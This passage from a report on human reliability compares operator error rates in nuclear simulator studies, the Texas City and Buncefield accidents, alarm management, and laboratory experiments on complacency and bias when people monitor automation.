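The third row comes from older analogue control rooms, so it is only a rough guide to how often supervisors in digital rooms make these errors. In the other rows, operators made errors about 17 times as often when carrying out actions as when gathering information.

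A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. For each type of task, Park and colleagues also give a range that has a 90% probability of containing the true rate under their statistical model.

| Task | Errors and opportunities | Estimated rate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifying an alarm | 1 of 1,387 | 0.11% | 0.01–0.28% |
| Checking the state of an indicator | 19 of 9,572 | 0.20% | 0.13–0.29% |
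| Judging a trend | 4 of 2,121 | 0.21% | 0.08–0.40% |
| Diagnosing the fault | 0 of 12 | 3.9% | 0.02–15% |
| Directing a control action (older rooms) | 53 of 830 | 6.4% | 5.1–7.9% |
| Operating a simple control | 37 of 2,762 | 1.4% | 1.0–1.7% |
| Controlling a changing process by hand | 29 of 556 | 5.3% | 3.8–6.9% |

The ranges for the three reading tasks are all below 0.5%, and those for the two kinds of control are at or above 1%. IDHEAS-ECA assigns 0.1% to both detection and execution in trained but infrequent scenarios. This is close to the observed rate for gathering information but only a twentieth of the observed rate for execution.

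The row for diagnosis is nearly useless, because crews made only 12 diagnoses and got all of them right. In 223 sessions in the older control rooms, however, Kim and colleagues counted 8 errors in 31 diagnoses, or 26%, with a range of about 15% to 40% by the same kind of calculation. Diagnosis in this count means looking for a cause without explicit guidance from the procedure, so it is unusually hard. Crews in those rooms made execution errors in 22 of 1,370 opportunities (1.6%) and information errors in 15 of 4,169 (0.36%). The older data therefore support SPAR-H's assumption that diagnosis fails at least ten times as often as action, while the digital data are too few to confirm or contradict it.

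The 0.12% rate shows that trained operators seldom misread what they are told to read, but it doesn't measure how often a supervisor watching for faults would miss a silent one. In these sessions the supervisor follows a procedure that lists what to check, and the operator looks at the right display because the supervisor has just asked about it. If a gauge drifts and no instruction mentions it, HuREX does not count an opportunity for error, so overlooking the gauge is not counted as an error.

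The error counts also depend on how activities are classified. When a supervisor forgets to order a check, HuREX classifies this as an error in directing the response, even though it means nobody makes the check. In the older rooms, supervisors skipped or got wrong 12 of 2,907 directions to gather information. Counting those 12 as noticing errors would raise the noticing total from 15 to 27.

### The American training database

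The NRC's own collection is the Scenario Authoring, Characterization, and Debriefing Application (SACADA), in which plant staff rather than outside analysts judge the crews. Instructors divide a training scenario into objectives, such as identifying which steam generator has a leak, and label each with the main kind of thinking it requires. After the exercise, they review the session with the crew and record any objective on which the crew's performance was unsatisfactory or less than satisfactory.

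In *Methodology for Supporting the Determination of Human Error Probabilities from Simulator Sourced Data*, Nelson, Grantom and Quintanar-Gago (2018) analysed 25,784 trials, each one crew's attempt at one objective. Instructors left about half of the trials unlabelled. The rest were labelled as follows.

| Type of objective | Trials | Unsatisfactory | Rate | Rate including "less than satisfactory" |
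|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection and monitoring | 2,771 | 16 | 0.58% | 1.37% |
| Diagnosis and response planning | 5,485 | 39 | 0.71% | 1.99% |
| Manipulation of controls | 3,463 | 47 | 1.36% | 2.37% |
| External communication | 1,072 | 15 | 1.40% | 2.05% |

Crews again did worst at acting and communicating and best at detection, but the gap is much smaller than in Korea. They failed at manipulation 2.3 times as often as at detection, or 1.7 times if the weaker ratings count as failures. The difference between detection and diagnosis is small enough to be due to chance.

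The gap may be smaller partly because SACADA uses larger units. *SACADA and HuREX part 2* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2021) explains that a SACADA objective can cover several steps of a procedure but carries only one label. If an operator misreads a gauge and then isolates the wrong steam generator, SACADA may record a failure of manipulation, whereas HuREX would record the misreading separately. That would bring the two rates closer together.

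The averages also hide large differences between situations. Two situations, which 27 crews faced between them, produced 6 of the 16 detection failures, a failure rate of 22%. In the most common detection situation, crews failed once in 157 trials, or 0.6%. This range suggests that the situation affects the chance of failure far more than the objective's label does. Failures in diagnosis and response planning clustered similarly, with 8 of the 39 occurring in just 31 trials.

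### One accident, two opposite answers

The trouble that clustering causes is easiest to see when analysts use SACADA to study a total loss of feedwater. In this accident, the steam generators slowly boil dry and can no longer cool the core. The crew must then switch to "feed and bleed", injecting water into the reactor's cooling system and letting it out through relief valves. For that to happen, a technical adviser has to notice that a status display has turned from green to red, the supervisor has to move to the right procedure, and an operator has to carry it out.

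Nelson and colleagues estimated the chance of failure from SACADA data, as did James Chang, an NRC analyst. Both analyses divided the job into the same three parts, and Kim and colleagues compared the results.

| Analysis | Monitoring | Deciding | Action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nelson | 0.33% | 5.3% | 0.50% | 6.1% |
| Chang | 1.3% (2 of 155) | 0.34% (4 of 1,169) | 0.24% (1 of 420) | 1.9% |

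By Nelson's figures, the crew is 16 times as likely to fail at deciding as at noticing the red display. By Chang's, crews fail most often at noticing, nearly four times as often as at deciding. Nelson and colleagues used only trials whose conditions exactly matched the accident, while Chang added trials in similar conditions to get a larger sample. Both choices are defensible, since exact matches are more relevant but leave few trials, and a broader match brings in easier or harder cases.

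Chang's ranking also depends on very few events: his monitoring rate comes from two failures, so one more or one fewer would change it by half. Even with more than 18,000 trials in the database, it is not possible to tell which step is weaker in this accident, because few of the trials resemble it and crews seldom fail.

### Whether crews catch their own errors

An operator who closes the wrong valve and reopens it a moment later adds one error to the Korean count, even though the plant may be unharmed. Analysts call correcting an error in this way "recovery", and it involves the same two steps, detecting the error and correcting it. *Estimating Recovery Failure Probabilities in Off-normal Situations from Full-Scope Simulator Data* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2016) cites a 1984 paper on emergencies by David Woods for the view that operators often manage a system by finding their own errors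 and removing or limiting the effects.

Their own counts are less encouraging. Across the 223 sessions in older control rooms, they identified 140 errors, and crews corrected 47 of them. The recovery failure probability, the share of errors that crews did not correct, was 66%. It was almost the same for skipped tasks (54 of 82) as for tasks done wrongly (39 of 58).

A colleague started 32 of the 47 recoveries, and the person who had made the error started the other 15. An alarm or indicator prompted only 5 recoveries, while a later instruction in the written procedure prompted 23. The remaining 19 had various sources, including operators who corrected a slip at once and colleagues who saw it happen. Procedures often require the crew to recheck the plant's state, and these checks seem to have exposed far more errors than the alarms did. Just under half of the recoveries happened during the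 same step as the error, and the average delay was about three and a half minutes.

The kind of error also mattered:

- **Skipped checks of an alarm or indicator:** crews recovered all 3.
- **Skipped simple control actions:** crews recovered 8 of 11, each time because a colleague stepped in.
- **Wrong diagnoses:** crews recovered 2 of 8, and in both cases the person who had made the diagnosis started the recovery.
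- **Misjudged trends:** crews recovered 1 of 7.

Kim and colleagues suggest that an operator who overlooks a button or alarm can notice it later because it keeps showing its state. But a trend appears on a small display that usually only one operator watches, and its values keep changing.

Park and colleagues compare these recoveries with those from the digital control rooms.

| Type of error | Recovered in older rooms | Recovered in digital rooms |
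|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | 6 of 17 (35%) | 15 of 27 (56%) |
| Interpreting the situation | 2 of 8 (25%) | 0 of 1 |
| Planning and directing the response | 23 of 83 (28%) | 40 of 146 (27%) |
| Execution | 9 of 20 (45%) | 10 of 77 (13%) |

In the digital rooms, crews recovered more than half of their information errors but only 13% of their execution errors. This left 12 unrecovered errors in 22,792 opportunities to gather information and 67 in 3,771 opportunities to act. Counting only unrecovered errors raises the ratio of the execution error rate to the information error rate from about 17 to about 34. Park and colleagues think that large shared displays may help crews recheck information, while the extra work of finding the right screen may make execution errors more likely, but they did not test either explanation.

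These figures don't show why the other errors went uncorrected. A crew that never noticed it had closed the wrong valve and a crew that noticed but could not reopen it both count as recovery failures, so the 66% combines missed errors with failed corrections. This makes the high rate for execution ambiguous. The crew first failed by taking the wrong action, but if nobody noticed the mistake afterwards, it went uncorrected because nobody detected it.

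The counts also depend on the analysts' judgement. Kim and colleagues published two papers in October 2016, each drawing on 223 sessions of the same 14 scenarios. One lists 49 errors in directing control actions and the other lists 68.

### Operators working alone, and with automation

Idaho National Laboratory has collected further data with simpler simulators. Its Simplified Human Error Experimental Program (SHEEP) uses two: Rancor, which imitates the main features of a plant, and the more complicated Compact Nuclear Simulator. The participants were 36 licensed operators and 36 nuclear engineering students. Each ran the simulator alone, so any recovery had to come from that person.

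Both groups recovered few errors. Licensed operators recovered 12 of 52 on Rancor and 3 of 27 (11%) on the harder simulator, while students recovered 6 of 68 and none of 82. Operators in the older Korean control rooms also recovered 11% of errors by themselves, and their colleagues recovered another 23%. A second person may therefore help a good deal, although some of those operators might have found the error themselves if a colleague had not spoken first.

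In all three recoveries on the harder simulator, the operator never realised anything had gone wrong. The procedure later required the same task or a related one, and doing it corrected the fault. The formula for combining the two failure rates leaves out such cases because it treats every unnoticed fault as uncorrected. A procedure that repeats important actions can correct some faults without anyone detecting them.

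In one SHEEP experiment, participants started up a simulated reactor on Rancor, using either automatic or manual control of the rods that regulate its power. With automatic control, the participant sets a target and presses "Go", which leaves time for other work. This includes watching the core temperature and using bypass valves to keep it below 399°C, above which the reactor shuts down. Many students stopped watching once the automation was running.

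Park and colleagues estimate that students were 4.1 times as likely to make an error on automated tasks as on manual ones. The estimate for licensed operators was 1.7 times, which was not statistically significant. Even the students' result met only a 90% confidence threshold, and the correlation behind it was very weak. Still, they observed a plausible mechanism, in which automation took over the action and the errors moved to monitoring.

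Results from students and from simplified simulators need careful interpretation. On the harder simulator, students made errors in 9 of 30 attempts to identify the overall state of the plant, while licensed operators made none in 30. A simpler simulator is not always easier to run. Licensed operators made errors in 15 of 43 attempts (35%) to control a changing process on Rancor, compared with 5% in the full-scope simulators. *A framework to collect human reliability analysis data for nuclear power plants* (Park, Boring and colleagues, 2022) presents the simplified experiments as a complement to full-scope studies, not a replacement for them.

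### Trained crews and their own mistakes

Even the full-scope data were collected under conditions that make problems easier to notice. Crews in training sessions know that something is about to go wrong, and they may have practised the same accident recently. Practice seems to make a large difference. Using a statistical model, Kim and colleagues estimated that in the older Korean control rooms, the odds of a supervisor skipping a direction to operate a control were about 25 times lower when the scenario was part of the current training programme. Someone on a quiet night shift has neither the warning nor the recent practice, and the lack of warning probably harms detection more than execution. Nelson and colleagues point out that the higher stakes in a real plant could either improve performance or worsen it.

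A larger obstacle to using these rates is that nearly all the errors were the crew's own, such as misreading an indicator or turning the wrong control. The rates therefore do not show how often operators would notice that the indicator or controller itself was wrong, which is what matters for supervising automation. Some scenarios did involve faulty automation, including 22 sessions in which the controller failed for the water level in the pressuriser (the tank that regulates reactor pressure). But the Korean tables pool errors from all scenarios by type of task, so they do not give the share of crews that noticed the failed controller or the share that then dealt with it.

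### Predictions compared with crews at Halden

NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) tested the models more directly, by comparing their predictions with how real crews performed. Organisations from ten countries took part. In a full-scope research simulator at Halden in Norway, the crews faced two kinds of accident, a ruptured steam generator tube and a loss of all feedwater, with some versions more complex than others. For each accident, the researchers defined specific failures, such as not starting feed and bleed before the steam generators dried out.

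The study compared 14 analyses, by teams using various reliability methods, with the crews' results. It checked whether each team had ranked the tasks in the right order of difficulty, identified the conditions that made them difficult, and given error probabilities within the range that the crews' results supported. Two teams used SPAR-H, so comparing their analyses gives some indication of how far a prediction depends on the analyst as well as the method.

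This is a better test of the models than checking their values against one another, but it counts failures of the whole task. A crew fails if it starts feed and bleed too late, whether because it missed the falling water level, hesitated over the decision or mishandled the valves. Nelson and colleagues report that their figure of 6.1% for this accident falls within the study's range of uncertainty. That supports their total but doesn't test how they divided it among the steps, since they could have attributed most failures to monitoring and still reached 6.1%. Comparing the predicted difficulties with the observed ones helps only partly, because a condition such as time pressure can make a crew either miss a cue or carry out the response badly.

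## False level readings at Texas City and Buncefield

The Halden comparison counted failures of the whole task. Accident investigators can sometimes separate detection from correction, because a plant's control system records what its screens showed and which controls the operators moved, and engineers can later work out what was happening in the equipment. In 2005, explosions occurred at a refinery in Texas and a fuel depot in England. In both cases, a gauge had shown a safe level of liquid in a vessel that was filling to the top, and nobody corrected the error in time.

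### Texas City, 23 March 2005

Operators at BP's Texas City refinery were restarting a 52-metre-tall distillation tower that separates a flammable liquid called raffinate into a light part and a heavy part. The heavy part collects at the bottom and leaves through a valve. That morning the valve stayed shut for about three hours while raffinate kept flowing in. The tower overflowed into a vent system, liquid spouted from the top of the vent stack, and the vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

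The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) compares the level on the operators' screen with the true level, which investigators calculated afterwards. The gauge covered only a 1.5-metre range near the bottom of the tower, and the screen showed the level as a percentage of that range.

| Time | Level on the screen | True level | Empty height left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night shift | 99% (2.7 m) | 4 m | 48 m |
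| 11:16 a.m. | 93% (2.6 m) | 20 m | 32 m |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% (2.6 m) | 30 m | 22 m |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% (2.4 m) | 43 m | 9 m |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% (2.4 m) | 48 m | 4 m |

The gauge showed the liquid level in the tower falling while it was rising. The Board said this was probably because nobody had calibrated the gauge for the liquid's density at working temperature. The control board operator accepted the reading because he expected the level to drop as the tower heated up.

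Two other instruments might have shown that the gauge was wrong, but neither worked. A separate high-level alarm never sounded, probably because worn parts had jammed, and the sight glass on the tower had been too dirty to read for years.

The operator had other cues. He had closed the outlet valve himself and knew it was shut. At 10:10 a.m. the control system showed 20,000 barrels a day entering the tower and 4,100 leaving. The outflow figure was false, since probably nothing was leaving, but even these readings meant that the tower was gaining about 660 barrels an hour while its displayed level fell.

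He could have noticed the fault by subtracting one flow from the other, but the two were on different screens, the system did not calculate the difference, and neither his training nor the startup procedure covered the calculation. He was also running two other units. BP estimated that routine work on all three took about 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift, not counting a startup. He had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row.

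The correction was just as simple. The operator could open the outlet valve from the control board, as he had done for three minutes before the restart, and the crew could stop the feed.

At 12:41 p.m. the crew noticed an abnormal rise in the tower's pressure. The liquid was compressing the gas above it, but the crew blamed overheating, a familiar problem from earlier startups, so they released some pressure through a vent valve and reduced the heat. The board operator also became concerned that no heavy raffinate was leaving the tower, and at 12:42 he began to open the outlet valve. This was the right action, although nobody in the crew knew that the tower was overfilling. But he opened the valve in stages, and liquid did not start to flow out until 12:59.

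By 1:04 about a third more liquid was leaving than entering. The level kept rising anyway, because the liquid expanded as it heated. The hot liquid flowing out made this worse by warming the incoming feed in a heat exchanger. The tower overflowed at 1:14.

This sequence suggests that the last moment at which noticing the overfilling would still have helped was probably between 12:42 and 12:59. An operator who noticed at 12:42 would have had 32 minutes and 9 metres of empty tower left. That was probably enough time to prevent the overflow by stopping the feed, cutting the heat and opening the valve fully at once. By 12:59 it was too late to rely on draining the tower, as events showed.

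The crew reacted to the overflow within about two minutes, but by then even a competent operator could not have prevented it. Noticing too late counts as a miss, so the crew counts as having missed the false level reading.

The crew noticed the accurate but abnormal pressure reading while there was probably still time to act, but they misdiagnosed it. The case could therefore be classified as a failure of correction instead of a failure to detect the false level reading. Failure to detect seems the better description, because the false level helped make overheating a believable explanation for the pressure.

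### Buncefield, 11 December 2005

The Buncefield depot, in Hertfordshire, stored fuel for London and the south-east of England. The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield* explains what went wrong there. (The authority consists of two British regulators, the Health and Safety Executive, or HSE, and the Environment Agency.) The main events were:

- **6:50 p.m., 10 December:** petrol began to flow into Tank 912, which held 6 million litres.
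- **3:05 a.m., 11 December:** the level on the screen stopped rising, although the tank was still filling.
- **By 5:37 a.m.:** petrol was spilling from vents in the tank's roof.
- **6:01 a.m.:** somebody pressed the fire alarm, and the vapour exploded almost immediately.

The explosion injured more than 40 people but killed nobody, and the fire lasted five days. Process Engineering's *Buncefield blast linked to faulty controls* (2006) gives the filling rate as 550 cubic metres an hour. At that rate, the tank took in about 1.4 million litres, nearly a quarter of its capacity, between when the gauge stuck and when the tank overflowed.

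The gauge had three high-level alarms, but they all used its reading, which had stuck below the lowest alarm level. The last protection was an independent switch near the top of the tank, which was supposed to sound an alarm and close the valves on the incoming pipeline if the petrol reached it.

Staff tested the switch by raising a lever to simulate a full tank, then returning it to horizontal, where a padlock was supposed to hold it. If the lever dropped any lower, it disabled the switch. The contractor that installed the switch seems to have thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering, so it left the padlock off. The switch could therefore pass its test and fail to work afterwards, and nobody at the site knew this.

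The frozen gauge was, in principle, easier to detect. But supervisors could view only one tank fully at a time, and the window for Tank 912 was stacked behind four others. A supervisor who brought it to the front would also have needed to know that petrol was still arriving, because the level in an idle tank does not move either. The control room had no independent display of whether the pipeline feeding Tank 912 was running or how fast. There is evidence that the supervisors were confused that night about which pipeline was filling which tank.

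The European Commission's Joint Research Centre reports that the gauging system had a function that could have made the comparison for supervisors. A supervisor could enter the intended movement of fuel, and the system could raise an alarm if the level did not move as expected. Apparently, nobody had set this up correctly for Tank 912. The COMAH Competent Authority adds that later versions of the system could give a warning when the level and the filling data were inconsistent.

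Correcting the fault was harder at Buncefield than at Texas City because the supervisors did not control the pipeline. To stop the flow, they had to telephone another terminal or use an emergency call point on the neighbouring site. Their screen also showed a red emergency stop button, but nobody had ever connected it, and several supervisors did not know this.

A supervisor therefore had to notice the problem early enough to make the call and stop the flow by 5:37. If that took ten minutes, for example, the supervisor could have noticed as late as 5:27, 2 hours and 22 minutes after the gauge stuck.

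The dead button shows how a failure to notice an error can hide a weakness in correction. If a supervisor had noticed the frozen reading at 5:30 and clicked the button, he might have waited several minutes for the valves to close before realising that nothing was happening. The tank would then have overflowed even though he had noticed in time. Because nobody noticed the frozen reading, nobody tried the button, and the accident looks like a failure of detection alone.

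The gauge had stuck 14 times since 31 August, about once a week. Sometimes supervisors freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle, and sometimes they called in the maintenance contractor, which never properly identified the cause. Supervisors logged only some of the failures, so the operations manager did not know how often the gauge stuck. One supervisor asked for a back-up switch because the gauge was becoming unreliable. The supervisors also brought in a small alarm clock, which they sometimes used as an extra reminder that a tank was nearly full.

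The staff therefore knew that the gauge was unreliable but failed to correct the problem by getting it repaired. On the night of the accident, they also failed to detect that it had stuck again. Noticing the stuck gauge that night or repairing it properly in September could have prevented the explosion.

### How late noticing uses up the time for correction

| | Texas City | Buncefield |
|---|---|---|
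| Readings first contradicted the level display | 10:10 a.m. or earlier | Soon after 3:05 a.m. |
| Estimated last moment for noticing | Between 12:42 and 12:59 p.m. | Shortly before 5:37 a.m. |
| Overflow | 1:14 p.m. | By 5:37 a.m. |
| Explosion | 1:20 p.m. | 6:01 a.m. |

In both accidents, the crew had more than two hours in which a simple action would have been enough. The longer a fault went unnoticed, the more they had to do and the less time they had. At Texas City, opening one valve at 11:50 a.m. might have solved the problem. At 12:42, solving it probably required several actions at once. After 1:14, the crew could only limit the release and warn people to leave.

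Warning people was difficult too. The liquid took about four minutes to reach the top of the vent stack, and the alarm on the drum beneath the stack failed, so the crew first heard of the release over the radio. About 15 seconds later, they began to shut off the furnace's fuel, and the valve closed five seconds before the explosion. They never stopped the feed. The operators said they had no time to sound the emergency alarm.

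At Buncefield, tanker drivers and members of the public saw the vapour cloud and alerted staff, but by then the usual emergency response was dangerous. Pressing the fire alarm button started a water pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud.

The earlier readings show that both crews had missed the fault for hours. If an analyst looked only at these last few minutes, the crews would seem to have noticed the danger and failed to correct it.

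### Alarms and the credit for an operator's response

A clear alarm can cut the chance of missing a fault from 0.05 to 0.0001, according to the NRC's values in IDHEAS-ECA. Engineers who rely on alarms in a chemical plant or fuel depot commonly use layer of protection analysis. As in a nuclear risk assessment, they multiply the frequency of the initial fault by the failure probability of each independent safeguard. If a tank's level controller fails once in 10 years, the operator fails to respond to the alarm one time in 10, and an automatic shutdown fails one time in 100, the tank overflows once in 10,000 years.

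The operator's failure probability of 0.1 is a customary value. According to Instrumentation Tools' *Alarm system management procedures*, anyone who claims a lower probability must treat the alarm and the operator together as a safety-related system, which must meet a formal grade of reliability called a safety integrity level. The system should also be independent of the ordinary process controls, so that one fault cannot disable both.

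HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* calls for every alarm to have a defined response and to sound early enough for the operator to carry it out. Step Change in Safety's *Human Factors* describes good practice as checking whether the operator can detect the problem, diagnose it, plan a response and act in the time available.

The limit of 0.1 restricts what an engineer may claim, so it is weak evidence of how often operators actually fail. It is about nine times SPAR-H's 0.011 for diagnosis and action together under ordinary conditions. It also combines the two steps, so it cannot show which is weaker.

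At Buncefield, the gauge's own alarms should not be counted as protection against a stuck gauge. In the example above, if the alarm depends on the same sensor as the failed controller, the alarm's chance of failing rises from 0.1 to 1 and the tank overflows once in 1,000 years.

At Texas City, by contrast, one of the alarms worked. It sounded at 3:09 a.m. and stayed on for the rest of the startup. It was set at 72% of the gauge's range, but operators routinely filled the tower beyond that to avoid running the furnace dry. During the previous 19 startups, the level had passed the alarm point 65 times. The day operator saw that the night shift had acknowledged the alarm, and he had no reason to act on an alarm that was nearly always on during a startup.

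The separate alarm might not have prevented the overflow even if it had worked. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that the board operator took the alarm's silence as confirmation that the level had dropped. A working alarm would have removed that false confirmation, but its set point was about 78%, and the false gauge reading did not fall to 78% until about 1:04 p.m. Until then, both the alarm and the gauge would have indicated a level above 78%. They would have conflicted only in the last ten minutes before the overflow, when it was probably too late.

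### Too many alarms at Milford Haven

Adding alarms can also make a fault harder to notice. On 24 July 1994, after an upset at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, liquid flowed into a distillation tower for several hours while its outlet was shut. The control system showed a shut valve as open, and the readings for the tower's level and outflow were also wrong. The tower overpressured, pipework further along the system failed, and the escaping hydrocarbons exploded.

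This time the operators had too many alarms to respond to effectively, according to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*. The screens also lacked an overview of the process, so the operators could not easily see that liquid was entering the tower but not leaving it.

Engineers call this an alarm flood. IChemE, a professional body for chemical engineers, describes it as alarms arriving faster than the operator can manage, such as more than ten in ten minutes. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* cites an industry guideline of no more than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. It also quotes an account of an Esso plant where investigators counted 8,500 alarms in a 12-hour shift, compared with the 72 that the guideline would allow in steady operation. At that rate, an operator has about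 five seconds to read each alarm, work out what it means and respond.

An alarm flood therefore makes both detection and correction harder. The operator has more trouble picking out the important alarm, and acknowledging the others takes time needed to correct the problem. Analysts may also struggle to tell which step failed, because an operator can silence an alarm without taking in its meaning.

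The operators at Milford Haven also made a wrong decision that no alarm could have prevented. They knew the plant was in trouble but, according to HSE, tried to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down.

One way around these problems is an automatic shutdown that does not wait for the operator. The COMAH Competent Authority endorses the view that safety systems should not rely on people responding to alarms. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board points out that the Texas City tower had no automatic shutdown for a high level. Tank 912 at Buncefield had one, but it did not work because a padlock was missing. With an automatic shutdown, the supervisor does not have to notice a rising level, but somebody still has to notice when the shutdown is broken.

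### Why accident reports cannot give a miss rate

People failed to notice a false reading for hours in all these accidents, but that does not establish that detection is the weaker step in process plants. Accident reports, like plant event reports, leave out the successes, such as a tank that a supervisor saved by distrusting a gauge. Larger collections of accidents have the same gap. The Board cites a review of 900 malfunctions in distillation towers, in which high liquid levels accounted for half of those that began at the base of the tower. That shows what to guard against, but not how often operators noticed a high level and lowered it.

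Even a complete and accurate file of accidents would give only the ratio of missed faults to failed corrections, which is *m* to (1 − *m*) × *c*. A file with twice as many misses as failed corrections could mean that supervisors missed half of all faults and failed to correct half of the rest, or that they missed 2% and failed to correct about 1% of the rest.

The records from the two sites in 2005 come a little closer to supplying the missing cases. In 15 of the 19 earlier startups at Texas City, operators let the level rise beyond the gauge's range, and in 8 of them it stayed there for more than an hour. None of those startups ended in a similar explosion. At Buncefield the gauge had stuck 14 times before the night of the accident. If supervisors had noticed every one of those failures in time, their miss rate would be 1 in 15, or about 7%. But the tank may have been idle or had plenty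 of room during some of those failures, and then supervisors could have overlooked the stuck gauge for hours without harm.

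## Laboratory tests of people monitoring automation

Unlike accident investigators, laboratory researchers plant the faults themselves, so they can measure directly what share of them each person misses. In the classic experiments, which simulate a cockpit, a volunteer does some tasks by hand while software monitors the gauges and occasionally fails to respond to a fault.

### Software with constant or changing reliability

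Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested 40 people in two experiments, reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, to see whether people miss more failures when the software's reliability stays constant than when it varies. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) describe the design more fully in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* and tried it on 24 adults.

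Each participant had three tasks on one screen. In the two manual tasks, they kept a target centred with a joystick and kept two fuel tanks at a set level by switching pumps. The third, monitoring four temperature and pressure gauges, was mostly automated. When a pointer moved away from its normal position, the software usually lit a red warning and corrected the fault in four seconds. When the software failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press the key for that gauge before the fault cleared itself.

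The researchers told participants to concentrate on the manual tasks. They also warned participants that the software was not completely reliable and told them to catch whatever it missed.

Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. In the constant group, the software missed 2 of them in every block for half the participants and 7 for the other half. In the variable group, it alternated between missing 2 and missing 7 from block to block.

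The two groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but the variable group detected significantly more failures in each of the next 11. Its detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's stayed low. Both groups had detected a similar, high share of faults when they did all three tasks by hand, so the constant group's low rate was not due to inability. When the researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but did not catch up.

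Parasuraman and colleagues called this complacency. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) defines complacency as failing to monitor an automated system adequately. The proposed explanation is that people form an early judgement of software that behaves consistently and stop questioning it, but keep questioning software whose reliability changes.

### Simulated flight with and without an aid

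*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people with and without an automated aid. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the experiment in detail. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a circle on a moving target, pressed a red or blue button when they passed a marker on the map, and pressed another button when a gauge entered its red zone. If three gauges did so together, they had to press "reset" instead.

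Half the students had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and each of these was a chance for an omission error. On six others, it gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted, so students could make a commission error by following it. The experimenters told students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always right.

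| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 6 unannounced events | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | not applicable |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 (94%) | 71.85 (82%) |
| Correct overall, of 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed nearly 14 times as many of the unannounced events as students without it. Only one student with the aid followed none of the six wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six. A trade magazine account in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) described the study as a warning about modern cockpit design.

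The last two rows of the table, by contrast, show that the aided students did better overall. The total even makes the unaided group look better than it was, because the averages add up only if Skitka credited those students with the six events in which the aid gave a wrong instruction, which could not mislead anyone who had no aid. Whether the aid is worth having therefore depends on how much harm its few errors can do.

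The students thought the aid's instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They still followed the aid when it was wrong, so excessive trust does not explain their errors well.

Loft (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, reports the same pattern in a newer experiment in which people looked for aircraft on conflicting courses. Participants were more accurate than when working unaided if the aid was right, and made more errors if it was wrong. Clinicians make the same kind of commission error when they accept mistaken computer advice.

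### Attention drawn to other tasks

People missed these failures when they also had a target to track and fuel to manage. When Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people only monitor the gauges, the participants detected failures very efficiently regardless of how reliable the software was, so the faults were easy enough to see.

Eye-tracking studies support this account. Merritt and colleagues describe research in which operators who missed automation failures had looked less at the part of the screen showing the automated process. They conclude that complacency is mainly a shift of attention towards manual work.

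However, neither experiment found that tracking improved, as it should have if attention had simply moved from the gauges to the joystick. Skitka's aided students tracked no better than the unaided ones. In the 1992 experiment, the constant group missed far more failures than the variable group but did not do significantly better at tracking or fuel management. The gain may have been too small to measure, or some of the attention may have gone to nothing useful.

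### Time on watch

Psychologists use the term "vigilance decrement" for the fall in detection as a person keeps watch. Time on watch alone can't explain the constant group's disadvantage, which emerged after about 20 minutes in the 1993 paper, because the variable group spent just as long at the same tasks and its detection rate rose to above 80%. Time on watch may still make an existing tendency worse.

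Mind-wandering is one possible cause. *Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision* (Somon, Campagne and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence that it becomes more frequent after only 20 minutes of supervising an automated system, and that people then respond more slowly and less accurately.

In their own experiment, they looked for signs of this in the electrical brain activity of 18 people who judged whether a simulated aircraft had chosen the right way round an obstacle, over two sessions of about 75 minutes. They expected alpha activity, a brain rhythm that tends to strengthen when attention lapses, to increase by the end. Instead, early alpha activity decreased. That doesn't rule out a decline in vigilance, but it doesn't support the simple idea that attention fades over the session.

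### Rare faults

Automation fails far more often in laboratory tests than in most workplaces. The software in the 1992 experiment failed at least twice every ten minutes, and Skitka's aid missed an event about every 11 minutes. By comparison, the gauge at Buncefield stuck about once a week.

People can miss a larger share of wrong outputs when those outputs are rare, even if they pay full attention. If the evidence is ambiguous and nearly all outputs are correct, a suspicious sign is usually a false alarm, so it makes sense to demand stronger evidence before objecting. Suppose a reviewer has a sensitivity of 2.2, as in the earlier signal detection example, and always chooses the cut-off that minimizes total harm. If a miss and a false alarm do equal harm, the equal-width model gives these rates.

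| Share of outputs that are wrong | Wrong outputs missed | Correct outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14% | 14% |
| 10% | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 84% | 0.07% |

The reviewer's ability to tell wrong outputs from correct ones is the same in every row. If a miss did ten times as much harm as a false alarm, the miss rate in the bottom row would drop to 48%, still more than three times the rate in the top row.

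The gauge experiments give mixed evidence on whether people miss a larger share of failures when failures are rare. In the constant group, participants whose software failed seven times per block did not detect a larger share of failures than those whose software failed twice, which Parasuraman and colleagues found somewhat surprising. However, Merritt and colleagues cite another experiment in which people detected more failures when reliability was lower, though they still did worse than people working manually. A gauge in the wrong position is also fairly unambiguous once somebody looks at it, so the calculation above applies better to reviewers of subtle errors than to this task.

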